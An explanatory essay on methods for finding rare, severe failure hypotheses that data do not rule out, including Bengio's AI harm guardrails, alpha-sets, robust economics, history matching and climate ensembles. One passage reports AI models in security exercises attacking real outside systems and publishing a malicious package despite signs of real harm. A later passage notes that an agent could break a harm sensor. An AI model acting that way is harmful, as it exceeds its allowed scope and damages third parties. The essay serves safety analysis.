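# Searching for rare, severe failure scenarios that the evidence does not rule out

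## Why look for dangers that the evidence does not rule out

Risk assessors usually use a model of how something works to estimate the probability of a disaster. But several models often fit the data about equally well, and one may give the disaster a negligible chance while another makes it likely. Some methods in statistics, engineering, finance and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) therefore search the models that the data do not rule out for any that predict severe harm with more than a set probability. If the search finds one, decision-makers know of a specific danger and can wait, run another test or choose a different course.

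### Two explanations of one record

In January 1986, NASA had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger on an unusually cold morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and some engineers feared that the cold would stop them from sealing. NASA launched, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the extrapolation behind the decision enormous, because the 23 earlier flights had launched at temperatures between 53 and 81 °F and this one was to launch at 31 °F.

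A hypothesis here is a model of how the world or a system works, precise enough to assign probabilities to observations and to harm. Under the "no effect" hypothesis about the seals, temperature makes no difference. Under the "cold limit" hypothesis, the seals work normally down to about 50 °F and often fail below it. The two predict nearly the same results between 53 and 81 °F, so 23 flights in that range provide little evidence for one over the other. But their predictions differ on whether the crew would survive a launch at 31 °F.

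Bayes' rule gives the degree of belief that each one deserves. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, and the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that came in. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability after the data:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

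where H is a hypothesis and D the data. Some invented figures show the rule at work. Let the prior be 0.8 for "no effect" and 0.2 for "cold limit", and the likelihoods 0.03 and 0.04. The products are 0.024 and 0.008, which add up to 0.032, so the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25. All those flights have moved "cold limit" from 20% to 25%.

The harm event is the yes-or-no outcome that the assessor defines in advance and wants to keep improbable. Here it is the failure of a joint on this launch. Suppose its probability is 1% under "no effect" and 60% under "cold limit". Weighting each figure by the posterior probability of its hypothesis gives the average harm probability: 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.1575, or about 16%. Roughly 95% of that comes from "cold limit", even though that hypothesis is probably wrong. A manager who considers only the better-supported hypothesis would estimate the risk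 at 1%.

The actual evidence was less evenly balanced. A teaching exercise from the University of Waterloo uses the case of the launch to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data. Two hypotheses sometimes seem equally well supported because somebody left out the observations that distinguish them, so it is worth checking for missing data before any search begins.

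Other ties between explanations remain no matter how much data of the same kind is collected. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives an example from the theory of causality, where even infinite observation can leave several causal models possible. Suppose the logs of a chemical plant always show a warning lamp and a closed valve together. The lamp's circuit may close the valve, or the closing valve may light the lamp, and years of logs fit both accounts. The accounts differ only in what happens if someone cuts the power to the lamp, which the logs don't cover. Cutting it is harmless if the valve lights the lamp, but dangerous if the lamp's circuit closes the valve.

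Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported four incidents in 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Several times the model saw signs that it was on the real internet and wrote in its reasoning that the next step of the attack would work either way. This was true, but the step would hurt people only if the internet was real.

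Anthropic found considerable evidence that the internet was real and judged the model's reasoning biased. But even a modest probability that it was real should have been enough for the model to stop. Better beliefs alone would not have solved the problem. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs of reality, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. This is a reason to put the check on a model's actions outside the model itself.

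### Not knowing the rule, and not knowing the roll

The shuttle example contains two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows which hypothesis about the seals is right, and even if "cold limit" is right, the joint fails only 60% of the time. The first kind is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or where it applies, which more data or better theory can in principle reduce. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines as randomness that the chosen modelling framework treats as irreducible.

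The distinction between chance and missing knowledge is clear only within a given model. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance. In a search, the classification is therefore partly a modeling choice. A gust of wind at launch can be a random event in a simple model and an unknown quantity to estimate in a more detailed one.

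A small risk of disaster can come from chance or from uncertainty about how a system works, and the difference matters. Imagine two rockets, each with a 1-in-1,000 probability of failing on its next flight. Engineers understand the old rocket thoroughly, and each of its flights carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. They are 99.9% sure that the new rocket never fails, but think there is a 0.1% chance that it fails every time. Over 1,000 flights, the old rocket has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the new rocket's chance is still 0.1%. A safe flight of the new rocket would rule out the possibility that it always fails, whereas a safe flight of the old rocket would not change the engineers' estimate of its risk.

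The two rockets also call for different searches. The old rocket needs a search over scenarios. A scenario is one course of events, or one setting of the uncertain quantities, that a hypothesis allows, such as a gust from the west together with a sticking valve. The new rocket needs a search over hypotheses, because the danger lies in a hypothesis that the simulator leaves out. An engineer could simulate a million flights under the favoured hypothesis and lose none of them. Mixed cases need both searches. For example, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1 in 20, under which 1 flight in 50 ends in disaster, also adds 1 in 1,000 to the probability of disaster.

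The smaller the calculated risk, the more the choice of hypothesis matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, they split the total:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

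Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but as Ord and colleagues reply, an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall.

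Their historical cases suggest that the chance of a flaw is higher than one in a thousand. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. An analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of one feared catastrophe below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had run for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected version put the risk even lower, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not prove that there is danger.

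The weak point of this calculation is the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, a catch-all for everything the report did not consider. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. A search over hypotheses can replace part of this catch-all with specific, testable alternatives, such as "lithium-7 also reacts".

### Bengio's two tasks

In February 2024 Bengio turned this concern into a research programme for AI. He criticised the usual training methods. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a neural network to make the observed data as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn reward. Both are likely to settle on one of the many hypotheses that would fit, because the training objective does not require finding the others. The trained system can then be confidently wrong about something important.

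He proposed keeping all the plausible hypotheses under consideration. In his scheme, a hypothesis is something like a computer program, and a program of L bits gets a prior weight proportional to 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Data then rule out most of the hypotheses. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones that remain, an action is safe when none of them predicts harm from it, because the correct hypothesis would then predict no harm either.

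Two tasks follow. The first is to characterise the plausible hypotheses, which means working out the posterior P(H | D). The second is to take a proposed action a in a context c and look for a hypothesis for which

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

The left-hand side is the probability that H is right and that harm follows. If the proposal is not evidence for or against H, this probability equals the posterior of H times the probability of harm under H. For the shuttle, that gives 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 for "no effect" and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 for "cold limit". With a threshold of 0.01, "cold limit" is enough to reject the launch. The test is slightly weaker than the argument that motivates it, because a hypothesis with a posterior below 0.01 can never trigger a rejection at that threshold, even if it predicts certain harm.

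Bengio saw two ways to finish the second task when the search finds nothing. One is to prove mathematically that no dangerous hypothesis exists. The other is to use a search method so good at finding dangerous hypotheses that its failure to find one is reassuring. Either way, the check applies to one action at a time. Bengio argued in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) that ordinary safety tests of AI systems are spot checks. They test special cases to judge the system in general, so a system that passes may still be dangerous in conditions that the testers did not think of.

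Averaging over hypotheses can hide a danger that the evidence does not rule out. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Suppose nine of ten members give a proposed action a 1% chance of harm and the tenth gives it 90%. A majority would approve the action. The average estimate is 9.9%, so the action would also pass a 10% limit on the average. If the tenth member is right, the committee has approved an action that will probably cause harm. Using the highest estimate avoids this underestimate. Since the correct member is one of the ten, the maximum can't be lower than the true probability.

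If each member is equally likely to be right, the average, 9.9%, is the correct figure to bet on. The maximum meets a stricter standard because it is a limit that holds whichever member is right, but using it lets one alarmist veto everything. Real theories also differ in credibility, so Bengio and colleagues take the plausibility of each into account and derive bounds on harm from the result.

The standard worry about all reasoning of this kind is that it could veto almost anything, since tiny probabilities would matter whenever the claimed disaster is big enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with the risk from AI, raises this worry and answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be enough for AI, but it doesn't solve the general problem. Ord and colleagues reply more usefully that what counts is the harm an action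 adds. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but if we know of no mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

The current version of Bengio's programme includes that comparison. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer when the difference between the two, measured in log-odds, passes a threshold. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's organisation LawZero, gives a toy example in which a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to a listed harm, and returns a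 symbol meaning "no prediction".

In outline, this guardrail relies on the posterior probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses, so it is closer to their collective estimate than to the most pessimistic one. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect a given hazard.

### The same question in other fields

Structural engineers look for the combination of load and weak material most likely to make a building collapse. Testers of aircraft systems search simulated encounters for the few that end in a collision, and testers of AI systems search for inputs that trigger a rare failure. In much of this work, people trust one model and search its scenarios. Climate scientists more often have to compare models, since several can reproduce the past century's climate and still project different amounts of future warming.

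In a reverse stress test, bank supervisors first set the size of the loss, then ask banks what could cause it. For its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the ECB asked each of 110 banks to construct a scenario that would cost it at least a set share of its capital. The ECB wanted the scenario most relevant to each bank, which did not have to be the most likely one.

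## When a scenario counts as consistent with the evidence

A search for dangers needs a rule for excluding hypotheses, because anyone can invent one under which the next flight explodes. The hypotheses that pass the rule form the plausible set, and a scenario counts as consistent with the evidence if at least one of them allows it. Risk managers who trust a single model can screen its scenarios directly, often by drawing an ellipsoid around the usual values of the risk factors and treating every shock inside it as plausible. Screening the hypotheses themselves is harder, and the available rules admit noticeably different hypotheses.

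### Cut-offs on probability

The simplest rule is to keep every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. In the shuttle example, "no effect" had a posterior of 0.75 and "cold limit" had 0.25, a third as much, so a cut-off at one tenth of the highest posterior keeps both. Researchers who search among neural networks use a similar rule, keeping networks whose log posterior is within a set amount of the highest they have found.

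An assessor could instead compare likelihoods, which don't depend on the prior, but this would admit contrived hypotheses. Suppose someone proposes that the seals behave exactly as "no effect" predicts on every flight so far and then fail on the next one. This hypothesis has the same likelihood as "no effect", so any likelihood cut-off that keeps one keeps the other, and only a prior can remove the contrived one. For instance, Bengio's simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, and the clause about the next flight adds bits.

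A weakness of posterior cut-offs is that the result depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Suppose an engineer replaces "cold limit" with 50 equally probable versions, with limits ranging from 50 °F down to about 40 °F. Together they still have a posterior of 0.25, and all of them predict trouble at 31 °F. But each has a posterior of only 0.005, which is 1/150 of that of "no effect", so the one-tenth cut-off drops all 50. The assessor should group hypotheses that make similar predictions about harm before applying the cut-off.

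Bengio and colleagues use a rule that compares each hypothesis with a running total. They rank the hypotheses from most to least probable, breaking ties arbitrarily, and keep the nth one if

p_n ≥ α × (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

where p_n is the posterior of the nth hypothesis and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With five invented posteriors and α = 0.1, the rule keeps three hypotheses:

| Rank | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Kept? |
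|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.06 | No |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | No |

This α-set is never empty, because the running total for the top hypothesis is its own posterior, and p_1 is at least α × p_1. For α below 1, the set is also finite, even when the list of hypotheses is infinite. Each hypothesis kept after the first supplies at least a fraction α of the new running total. The old total was therefore at most 1 − α of the new one, so adding the hypothesis multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at p_1 and can't exceed 1, so this can happen only finitely many times. With p_1 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the set can hold at most seven hypotheses.

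A finite set matters because the next step is to find the highest harm probability in it, and Bengio and colleagues use that maximum to prove a bound on the true risk. The rule also keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at least α, since the running total never exceeds 1. Below α, the tie-break can decide which hypotheses are kept. For example, if a leading hypothesis has posterior 0.10 and 90 others have 0.01 each, then with α = 0.05 the rule keeps the leader and ten of the others, and the tie-break decides which ten. If only one of the 90 predicts a disaster, the search will probably miss it. Lowering α to 0.01 keeps all 91 hypotheses.

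### Models that the data could not tell apart

Some economists instead keep a model if a statistician with the available data would often confuse it with the favoured one.

Standard macroeconomic models assume that people know the true model of the economy, on the grounds that they would eventually notice any error. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, pointed out that this argument implicitly relies on an infinite history of observations, while real people have only a short one. The decision-maker in their theory has a baseline model but wants choices that also work under alternatives that the data cannot easily rule out.

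To measure how hard an alternative is to dispose of, take a baseline model A and an alternative B, and treat them as equally likely beforehand. A statistician sees a record of fixed length and picks whichever model gave it the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the average rate of mistakes:

p = ½ × P(picks B, if A is true) + ½ × P(picks A, if B is true)

A detection error probability of 0.5 means the data are no better than a coin toss for telling the two models apart, and a value near 0 means the data would almost always identify the right one. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) recommends using this probability to keep the degree of caution empirically plausible.

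QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online economics lecture, works through a case with an exact formula. Each quarter a random shock hits consumption. Its average is 0 under the baseline and w under the alternative, and its standard deviation is 1 under both. Over T quarters, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has an average of w²T/2 in favour of the true model and a standard deviation of |w|√T. The statistician errs when chance pushes it past zero to the wrong side, which takes a deviation of |w|√T/2 standard deviations. So

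p = Φ(−|w|√T / 2)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

With 235 quarters of data, a shift of w = −0.167 gives a detection-error probability of 10%. One unit of shock changes consumption by about 0.5%, so the shift lowers growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point per quarter. That difference is too small to see reliably in the record, but over 60 years it leaves consumption about 18% lower than under the baseline.

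Reducing the error by waiting for more data takes decades. By the formula, cutting it from 10% to 5% takes about 65% more data, or 38 more years. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) fitted a richer model to American data from 1947 to 2018 and similarly estimated that halving the error would take about 32 more years.

Nobody has a principled way to choose the cut-off. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) accepts alternatives with a detection-error probability of at least 20%, while *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) suggests values such as 1% or 5%. For the 235 quarters above, a 20% cut-off allows shifts of up to 0.11, and a 1% cut-off allows shifts of up to 0.30.

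Researchers also differ on which alternatives to test. Hansen and Sargent's original approach finds the worst model for a particular decision and checks whether the data could distinguish it from the baseline. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* instead fixes a neighbourhood of models around the baseline, each with a detection-error probability of at least p. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* likewise includes every alternative that a hypothetical future test would not have a high enough chance of distinguishing from the baseline. A fixed neighbourhood is more convenient for comparing several actions, because the assessor can judge them all against the same set of models.

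Anderson and colleagues say their statistical problem is deliberately too simple. It has two equally likely models, and a choice must be made between them after a fixed amount of data. Both mistakes count as equally bad, though mistaking a dangerous world for a safe one is usually much worse than the reverse. The detection-error probability is calculated over records the models could have produced, so an alternative can score well and still fit the actual record badly. Because the models start at even odds, the contrived hypothesis about the next flight gets the maximum score of 0.5.

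### Discarding only what clearly fails

In history matching, the analyst throws out the model settings whose results clearly conflict with the observations and keeps the rest. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjusted a reservoir model until it reproduced the field's past production and pressure. Statisticians at Durham University extended the idea from finding one match to finding all of them. *Galaxy Formation* (Vernon, Goldstein and Bower, 2014) applied it to Galform, a simulation of how galaxies form and grow.

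Call a setting of the simulator's unknown inputs x, its output f(x) and the matching observation z. Even the right setting will not reproduce z exactly, because instruments err and because the simulator simplifies reality. The method compares the misfit with what those two errors could explain:

I(x)² = (f(x) − z)² / (variance of observation error + variance of model error)

Analysts commonly discard any setting x whose implausibility, I(x), exceeds 3. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) justifies this cutoff with the rule that any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean.

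Suppose an instrument reads 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for observation error and 0.4 for model error. The two combine to 0.5, so an analyst who keeps settings with outputs within three standard deviations of the reading accepts outputs between 8.5 and 11.5. If the analyst assumes that the simulator is perfect, the range shrinks to between 9.1 and 10.9. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) makes that assumption and acknowledges that it removes more settings. Removing too many settings is the riskier error in a search for severe failures, because a discarded setting may be the one that predicts the disaster. Model error is difficult to measure. Iskauskas and colleagues set part of it at 1% to 3% of each observed value when calibrating simulations of particle collisions, and Vernon and colleagues say that much of it depends on expert judgement.

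A setting that survives is only "not yet ruled out". Its implausibility may be low because it fits the evidence well, or because the errors are so large that almost any setting would pass.

Simulators usually have many outputs, and the strictest version of the method discards a setting if any one output is too far from the observed value, which can be too strict. Iskauskas and colleagues had 432 observations to match. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, even the correct setting would miss at least one observation by more than three standard deviations about 69% of the time. An analyst can allow for this by judging each setting on its second- or third-worst output.

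Analysts can rarely run the simulator for every combination of inputs. Galform has 17 inputs and takes about 20 hours per run, so Vernon and colleagues used an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that also estimates its own error. That error goes into the denominator of the formula along with the other two errors, which helps keep poorly explored regions from being ruled out too early. The analyst discards the implausible inputs, runs the simulator again in the region that remains, builds a better emulator there and repeats the process. None of the 993 runs in the first wave for Galform gave an acceptable match.

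Sometimes every simulator setting is ruled out, which Vernon and colleagues treat as a strong warning of problems with the simulator or the data. Iskauskas and colleagues point out that a posterior gives no such warning by itself, because it always returns the least bad settings, however bad they are. The α-set doesn't give one either, because it always keeps the leading hypothesis. If every hypothesis on the list fits badly, there is no particular reason to treat the most pessimistic one as a limit on the true risk. An assessor who uses a posterior rule should therefore also check that the best hypothesis fits the data in absolute terms.

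### Climate models that agree about the present

In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (January 2005), Stainforth, Aina and colleagues varied the uncertain parts of one climate model to study its climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in average global temperature after carbon dioxide doubles.

Stainforth and colleagues started from a model built by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain, such as how fast ice falls and how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Experts had supplied two or three plausible values for each parameter. More than 90,000 volunteers ran the simulations on their home computers. Stainforth and colleagues analysed 2,578 runs, while the largest earlier ensemble with a complex climate model had 53, according to openDemocracy.

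Each run simulated 15 years to calibrate the flow of heat in a simplified ocean, then 15 years without extra carbon dioxide, then 15 years with carbon dioxide doubled. The researchers removed duplicates and unstable runs, then averaged runs that differed only in their starting conditions. This left 414 versions of the model. They excluded six of these because the simplified ocean had produced a spurious cooling.

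The remaining versions had sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most clustered near the standard model's 3.4 °C, but 4.2% were above 8 °C. This range was more than twice as wide as that of the models in the latest report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

To see whether the present climate could rule out the extremes, the researchers compared each version with observations of temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two flows of heat between air and sea. Every version did at least as well as some other leading climate model, so the comparison gave no reason to reject either extreme. This test was looser than history matching because it judged the versions against the errors of other models, without separately estimating how much misfit was tolerable. The researchers also warned that the scores were not likelihoods.

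The 4.2% share depends on which parameters the researchers chose to vary, so it is not a probability either. When they left out all changes to one parameter, which governs how rising air mixes with its surroundings, no version exceeded 8 °C. Leaving out changes to a different parameter raised the share to 4.9%. The ensemble does show that the model can simulate the present climate realistically and still produce extreme warming.

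Feedbacks explain why the high end was so hard to exclude. Mongabay's *Climate sensitivity to rising CO2 levels still uncertain* (2007) describes work by Roe and Baker, who start from the 2.2 °F (about 1.2 °C) of warming that doubled carbon dioxide would cause alone. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which causes more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, and that extra warming is amplified in the same way, the total is 1.2/(1 − f). With f = 0.65 the total is 3.4 °C, and with f = 0.85 it is 8 °C. Observations can rule out the larger figure only if they constrain the feedbacks closely.

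Later evidence lowered the high end. The IPCC's 2021 assessment combined studies of individual feedbacks with the warming since the nineteenth century and the record of ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, well below the versions at 8 or 11 °C. The warming record and ancient climates show how the planet responded to past disturbances, which is more informative about sensitivity than averages of the present climate. Those averages still allow a wide range of sensitivities. *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (2026) notes that several combinations of parameters can produce similarly acceptable average climates, which is known as equifinality.

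### Where the rules disagree

No amount of ordinary data can settle whether the chemical plant's lamp circuit closes the valve or the valve lights the lamp. Each hypothesis can reproduce the same logs, because the same joint probability factors in either direction:

P(lamp) × P(valve | lamp) = P(valve) × P(lamp | valve)

Causal models that observation alone can't separate form what Bengio calls a Markov equivalence class. Two models in the same class give any logs the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors. History matching and detection-error probabilities keep both models, but a posterior rule keeps both only if the prior was reasonably balanced. If someone starts out 99% sure that the valve lights the lamp, a cut-off at one twentieth of the best posterior excludes the dangerous alternative from the start, and further logs will not bring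 it back.

Cutting the lamp's power would separate them, but that is the dangerous act itself, so the plant's operators should try it during a shutdown.

Records of harm create a worse version of the same problem. Suppose a sensor logs gas leaks, and a safety system learns about leaks from the log. Under one hypothesis "harm" means a real leak, and under another it means a logged leak. Bengio and colleagues show that two such hypotheses predict the same observations while the recording works, so the data do not favour either. Then the sensor fails during a leak and the log shows nothing. If an empty log had a 1% chance under the real-leak hypothesis and a 99% chance under the logged-leak hypothesis, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of the logged-leak hypothesis. An α-set with α = 0.05 then excludes the real-leak hypothesis during a real leak. An AI agent that benefits when no harm appears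 in the log would also have a reason to break the sensor.

The α-set gives some protection before the first recording failure, but not after it. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability that the set holds both hypotheses until that failure approaches one as α shrinks towards zero. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, a system that acts on it can refuse the first attempt to tamper.

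Changing the prior can move a hypothesis into or out of an α-set without any change in the data. With a prior of 20%, "cold limit" had a posterior of 25% and was inside the set with α = 0.1. If the prior is 5% and the likelihoods stay the same, the posterior falls to 6.6% and the hypothesis is outside the set. The change in prior would not affect the result of a cut-off on likelihood alone, or the detection-error probability.

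A simplicity prior does not remove the difficulty. "Cold limit" takes longer to write down than "no effect" because it has to specify a temperature. If it takes three extra bits, its posterior is 14% and it stays in the set, but if it takes four, its posterior is 7.7% and it drops out. The number of bits depends on the language used to write the hypotheses, which is unrelated to how rubber seals behave. Choosing a much smaller α helps, and the theorem behind the α-set requires α to be smaller than the prior of the true hypothesis multiplied by the accepted chance of excluding it. But nobody knows that prior without knowing which hypothesis is true.

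An assessor can calculate the lowest prior at which a scenario counts as consistent with the evidence. For "cold limit", with α = 0.1, that prior is about 7.7%. The engineers and managers could then have argued about whether the idea that cold stops the seals from working deserved at least that much belief before the flights began.

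## Rules for weighing plausibility against severity

Once an assessor knows which hypotheses the evidence leaves open, they have to decide how much weight to give an improbable one that predicts a disaster. Four rules for setting this weight can lead to different conclusions about whether the same action should go ahead.

### Four rules applied to one reactor

Suppose a chemical company wants to run a reactor hotter than before. The harm event is an explosion, and the engineers have four hypotheses about what the heat will do. The figures are invented. The last column is p, the posterior probability of each hypothesis, times h, the probability of an explosion under that hypothesis.

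| Hypothesis | p | h | p × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stable": the mixture tolerates the heat | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| "Weak cooling": the cooling system barely copes | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| "Impurity": a contaminant makes the hot mixture unstable | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |
| "Breakdown": the mixture itself decomposes | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00099 |

The joint threshold is Bengio's test, which rejects an action if any single hypothesis has

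p × h > t

With t = 0.002, "impurity" is enough to stop the company.

The product rule also uses the largest p × h, but only to choose the cautious hypothesis. It then compares that hypothesis's h alone with a limit on acceptable harm. Here the cautious hypothesis is "impurity", and its h is 0.5.

The worst-case rule takes the highest harm probability, h, in the plausible set. When the plausible set is the α-set, the result depends on α. At α = 0.05, the set contains "stable" and "weak cooling", so the highest h is 0.02. At α = 0.005, it also contains "impurity", which raises the highest h to 0.5.

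The average rule adds up the last column:

0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0045 + 0.00099 = 0.00819

If the company accepts harm probabilities of up to 0.1, the hotter setting passes under the average rule and under the worst-case rule at α = 0.05. It fails under the product rule and under the worst-case rule at α = 0.005.

The joint threshold needs its own limit because it applies to a product, which is usually much smaller than a harm probability. With t = 0.1, "impurity" could never cause a rejection, because its posterior is only 0.009. Each product is one term of the average, so the joint threshold is a partial check on the average, although it resembles a worst-case rule. It is never stricter than a limit of the same size on the average.

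### The near-copies problem

Now suppose a chemist lists 100 contaminants that could make the mixture unstable, all equally likely, and replaces "impurity" with 100 hypotheses that each name one of them. Each has a posterior of 0.00009 and still predicts an explosion with probability 0.5. Nobody has learned anything new about the reactor, but several of the verdicts change:

| Rule | Before the split | After the split |
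|---|---|---|
| Joint threshold, t = 0.002 | 0.0045, reject | 0.0018, approve |
| Product rule, limit 0.1 | 0.5, reject | 0.02, approve |
| Worst case, α = 0.05, limit 0.1 | 0.02, approve | 0.02, approve |
| Worst case, α = 0.005, limit 0.1 | 0.5, reject | 0.02, approve |
| Average, limit 0.1 | 0.00819, approve | 0.00819, approve |

Like the 50 versions of "cold limit", the contaminants go unflagged because three of the rules test each hypothesis separately. An assessor who describes the dangers in more detail therefore gets fewer warnings. The average doesn't change, because the 100 small products still add up to 0.0045.

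Lowering α does not restore the old answer, because "breakdown" now ranks above every individual contaminant. As α falls past about 0.001, the highest harm probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.99. The theorem behind the α-set doesn't justify keeping the old α either. If one of the contaminants is the true explanation, its prior is a hundredth of what "impurity" had, so α must be a hundred times smaller for the theorem to apply.

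Researchers who wrote programs to find the most probable explanation of an event met the same problem. *Relevant Explanations* (Shimony, 2013) gives the example of Jack, who turns up at the train tracks. He may have gone there on purpose, by any of 99 equally likely means, or kidnappers may have taken him, which is 50 times less likely than his going on purpose. Each means has only 1/99 of the probability that he went on purpose, so kidnapping is about twice as probable as any one of them, such as walking or taking the bus. A program that has to name the means will therefore conclude that somebody kidnapped Jack.

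Shimony's remedy lets the program give "he walked or took the bus or …" as a single explanation. Without limits, the most probable explanation would be "anything happened", which is useless, so he allows a combination only if it matches an existing concept and the evidence is equally probable whichever member is true. An assessor who groups hypotheses by the harm they predict may also need different groups for different actions, since two contaminants that are equally dangerous in a hot reactor may differ in a cold one.

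Merging can also discard important information. *A Probabilistic Network of Predicates* (Lin, 2013) describes a similar puzzle, in which a man receives a message that his house alarm has gone off, and any of 50 neighbours might have phoned. Listing the neighbours separately makes a practical joke by his secretary look more probable than a burglary. But merging them hides who phoned, which can matter because one neighbour is notorious for making things up.

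A related problem, which statisticians call dilution, can distort even the average. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) explains that giving every model on a list the same prior gives a group of redundant models more probability than it should have. The reactor's average stayed the same because the 100 contaminants shared the weight of the hypothesis they replaced. If each had instead received that full weight, the average would have risen from 0.8% to 24%.

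The usual fix is a dilution prior, which *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes as assigning a reasonable amount of probability to the whole cluster and then spreading it evenly over the members. Some economists do this by giving equal prior probability to each theory, meaning a family of similar models, instead of to each model. But someone has to decide which models belong to the same family, and the data may not help much. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a comparison of three priors that led to about equally good predictions but very different results about which variables belonged in the model.

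A dilution prior protects the average but not a threshold on individual hypotheses. It makes each near-copy's posterior small, which is how the contaminants fell below the threshold. Longer lists also shrink posteriors, even without near-copies. According to *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019), the posterior of every model, including the true one, falls as experimenters add models to the list. The paper calls the results conservative because experimenters become slower to back any one model. In a search for harm, the effect is the opposite of conservative because it delays warnings.

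*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends stacking, which duplicated models do not affect. Stacking chooses the weights of all the models together so that their combined prediction performs as well as possible. It works well for forecasting more of the same kind of data, but it is less suited to the reactor, where the hypotheses differ mainly in what they predict at a temperature nobody has tried.

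A different plausible set offers some protection. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) add hypotheses from most to least probable until their total posterior exceeds β. The omitted hypotheses then total less than 1 − β, so a danger with a larger combined posterior always keeps at least one hypothesis in the set, however finely it is divided. With β = 0.995, this set gives 0.5 before the split. After the split, it needs "breakdown" and 45 of the contaminants to exceed β, and it gives 0.99. The answer still depends on how the hypotheses are counted, but here the error is towards caution.

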